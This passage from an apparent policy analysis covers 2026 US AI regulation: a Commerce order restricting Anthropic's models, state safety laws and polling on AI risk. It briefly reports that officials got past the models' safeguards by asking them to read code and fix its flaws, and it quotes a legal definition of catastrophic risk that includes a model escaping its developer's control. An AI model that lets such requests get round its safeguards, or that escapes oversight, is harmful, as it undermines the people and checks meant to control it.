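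The task force has 120 days to report. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter proposes considering whether to require labs to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. This measure, too, addresses break-ins. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, did refer to what the executives believe. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports him saying that companies that think they are releasing products they can't control should take their responsibilities under existing law seriously. A plaintiff's lawyer could make the same argument and cite a chief executive's p(doom) as evidence.

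### The order against Anthropic's models

The toughest federal action of 2026 was against Anthropic, the company that had been most vocal in asking for tough federal action. The Commerce Department's June order took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market and barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The Associated Press called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models (Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026)).

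The reported reasons for the US order blocking foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models concern the models' safeguards rather than the company's own warnings. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways past the safeguards. Anthropic said that the order gave no specifics and that the company had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow technique, which mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic's account in The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*, the flaws found this way were minor and other companies' models could find them too.

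Altman had mocked Anthropic's "fear-based marketing" in April, but the government still got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because officials judged it about as capable as the models they had just restricted. This suggests that the government was reacting more to what the models could do than to what anyone had said about them. Anthropic's months of warnings may still have decided whose model it examined first.

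When the department lifted the order on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity (The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). These commitments resemble parts of Amodei's June proposal, but they don't include the independent tester or the protections against arbitrary decisions. Altman, whose company was also affected, said he didn't mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers" (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

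A company that asks for the government to have the power to block dangerous models can't choose which official will use that power, or against whom. Trump later boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

### State laws and who backed them

The states have gone further than Congress. State legislation is also the easiest place to compare what a company's leaders say about the danger with what the company does about it, because bills have numbers, votes and letters of support.

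| Bill | Result | Companies' positions |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate Bill 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it; Musk supported it; Anthropic thought, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| California Senate Bill 53 | Signed, September 2025 | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI asked the governor to count companies that follow federal or European rules as complying |
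| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, December 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the final version |
| Illinois Senate Bill 315 | Passed, early 2026 | Anthropic supported it |

California's Senate Bill 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, including one in which a model escapes its developer's control. The bill doesn't give the state power to stop a release. New York's law has similar aims but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

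In Anthropic's June essay, Amodei writes that the company helped pass three of these laws. Anthropic supported them when most of its rivals didn't, which counts in its favour. But it was already publishing its safety procedures, so the laws mostly required competitors to do the same. Musk's support for Senate Bill 1047 is more surprising, because the bill would have regulated xAI and he had no safety record to promote.

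OpenAI's position on New York's law looks different if you also count the political activity of its co-founder Greg Brockman. The company welcomed the version the governor signed, but a political fund backed by Brockman had already announced a campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress.

The 2023 extinction statement has one direct link to a bill. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and its political arm co-sponsored Senate Bill 1047 the following year. Altman had signed the statement, but his company opposed the bill. The organisers, rather than the chief executives who made the statement famous, turned the concern into a text that legislators could vote on.

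The federal government has been opposing state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones (Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the following week. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei opposes any broad federal law that would override state AI laws.

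### What the polls asked

Polls from September 2026 suggest that many Americans are worried about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

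Several pollsters also asked about the speed of AI development, including CBS News in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and AP-NORC in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Fox News published *Voters say go slow on AI development* in December 2025, nine months before Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay.

| Poll | Date | People asked | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
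| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | Most wanted to slow it but not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos | The same | The same | Develop AI safely, or stay ahead of the world | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Four options for AI companies | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
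| AP-NORC | September 2026 | Adults | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Support for going more slowly therefore runs from 55% to about 80%, depending on the question. The pollsters asked different people different questions, so a gap between two polls is not good evidence that opinion changed. For example, comparing the Fox result with the similar Reuters/Ipsos choice would suggest that support for caution fell from 80% to 73% after the most widely read warning in history. Two polls that show a rise would be equally weak evidence.

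Most Americans already thought AI threatened humanity's future before Altman testified to Congress and signed the extinction statement in May 2023. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 Americans that month found that 61% held this view. The interviews ended the day before he testified and two weeks before he signed the statement.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

To measure a change in opinion, pollsters need to ask the same question before and after. Reuters/Ipsos has asked about AI's effect on society since March. The share of respondents who thought the effect was negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest in that period.

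The margin of error on the September poll is 3 points. The difference between two polls is less certain than either of them, because both can be wrong. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin on the change is

3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points

so the true change was probably somewhere between a fall of 1 point and a rise of 7. That range includes no change at all. To have a good chance of detecting a real rise of 3 points, Reuters/Ipsos would have needed about 4,000 people in each poll, roughly three times as many as it asked.

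The comparison still has some value. The August poll came after the Hugging Face break-in, and the September poll came after Coxon, Amodei, Altman and Trump had all spoken, so the period between them covers the weeks of warnings fairly well. In September, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. If warnings on this scale had changed many minds about AI's effect on society, the figure on that question should have risen by more than 7 points, and it probably didn't.

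Quinnipiac's polls cover a longer period. In September, 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollsters describe as little changed since 30 March. Those six months included Claude Mythos Preview, the export-control order, the break-ins and the whole September argument.

Neither question was about extinction, so fear of it could have risen while these answers did not change. Someone might think both that AI is helpful at work and that it could end the world. The warnings may also have changed how much people cared rather than what they thought. A voter who was already uneasy might have begun to choose candidates based on that unease, and these questions would not detect it.

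People's own explanations suggest that lab leaders aren't the main influence on their views. In the Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver's first concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks. When he talks about robots killing everybody, he cites *The Terminator*. He is only one man, but that film came out 39 years before the extinction statement.

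Opinion also differs by party. About three quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Republicans may be following Trump, or they may be less inclined to favor regulation in general. If they are following him, his "hoax" posts could have offset some of the effect of the warnings, and neither effect would be visible in the national average.

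### Testing who gives the warning

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust in them at all and 29% had not much. This distrust predates September. In a May CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,064 adults, large majorities thought AI companies promoted the technology to gain power for themselves and to replace workers (CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026)).

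People might ignore a chief executive's warning about AI because it comes from someone who sells AI. Or they might believe it for the same reason, thinking that such a person wouldn't call AI dangerous unless he had to. Ordinary polling can't separate these two effects, because everyone in the country heard about the same warnings from the same people in the same two weeks.

An experiment could test whether a warning's effect depends on who gives it. Hoes and Gilardi varied the topic of their headlines but not the speaker. A follow-up could show every participant the same sentence, such as "There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years", and attribute it at random to the head of an AI company, an employee who has just resigned, a professor with no shares in AI, or nobody.

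Everyone would then answer the same questions about the danger and particular laws. With about 1,600 people in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in support for a law. They should describe the speakers by job rather than by name, since many people now have an opinion of Altman or Musk that has little to do with extinction. They should also ask again a month later, because answers given right after reading a warning about extinction may not last until the next election.
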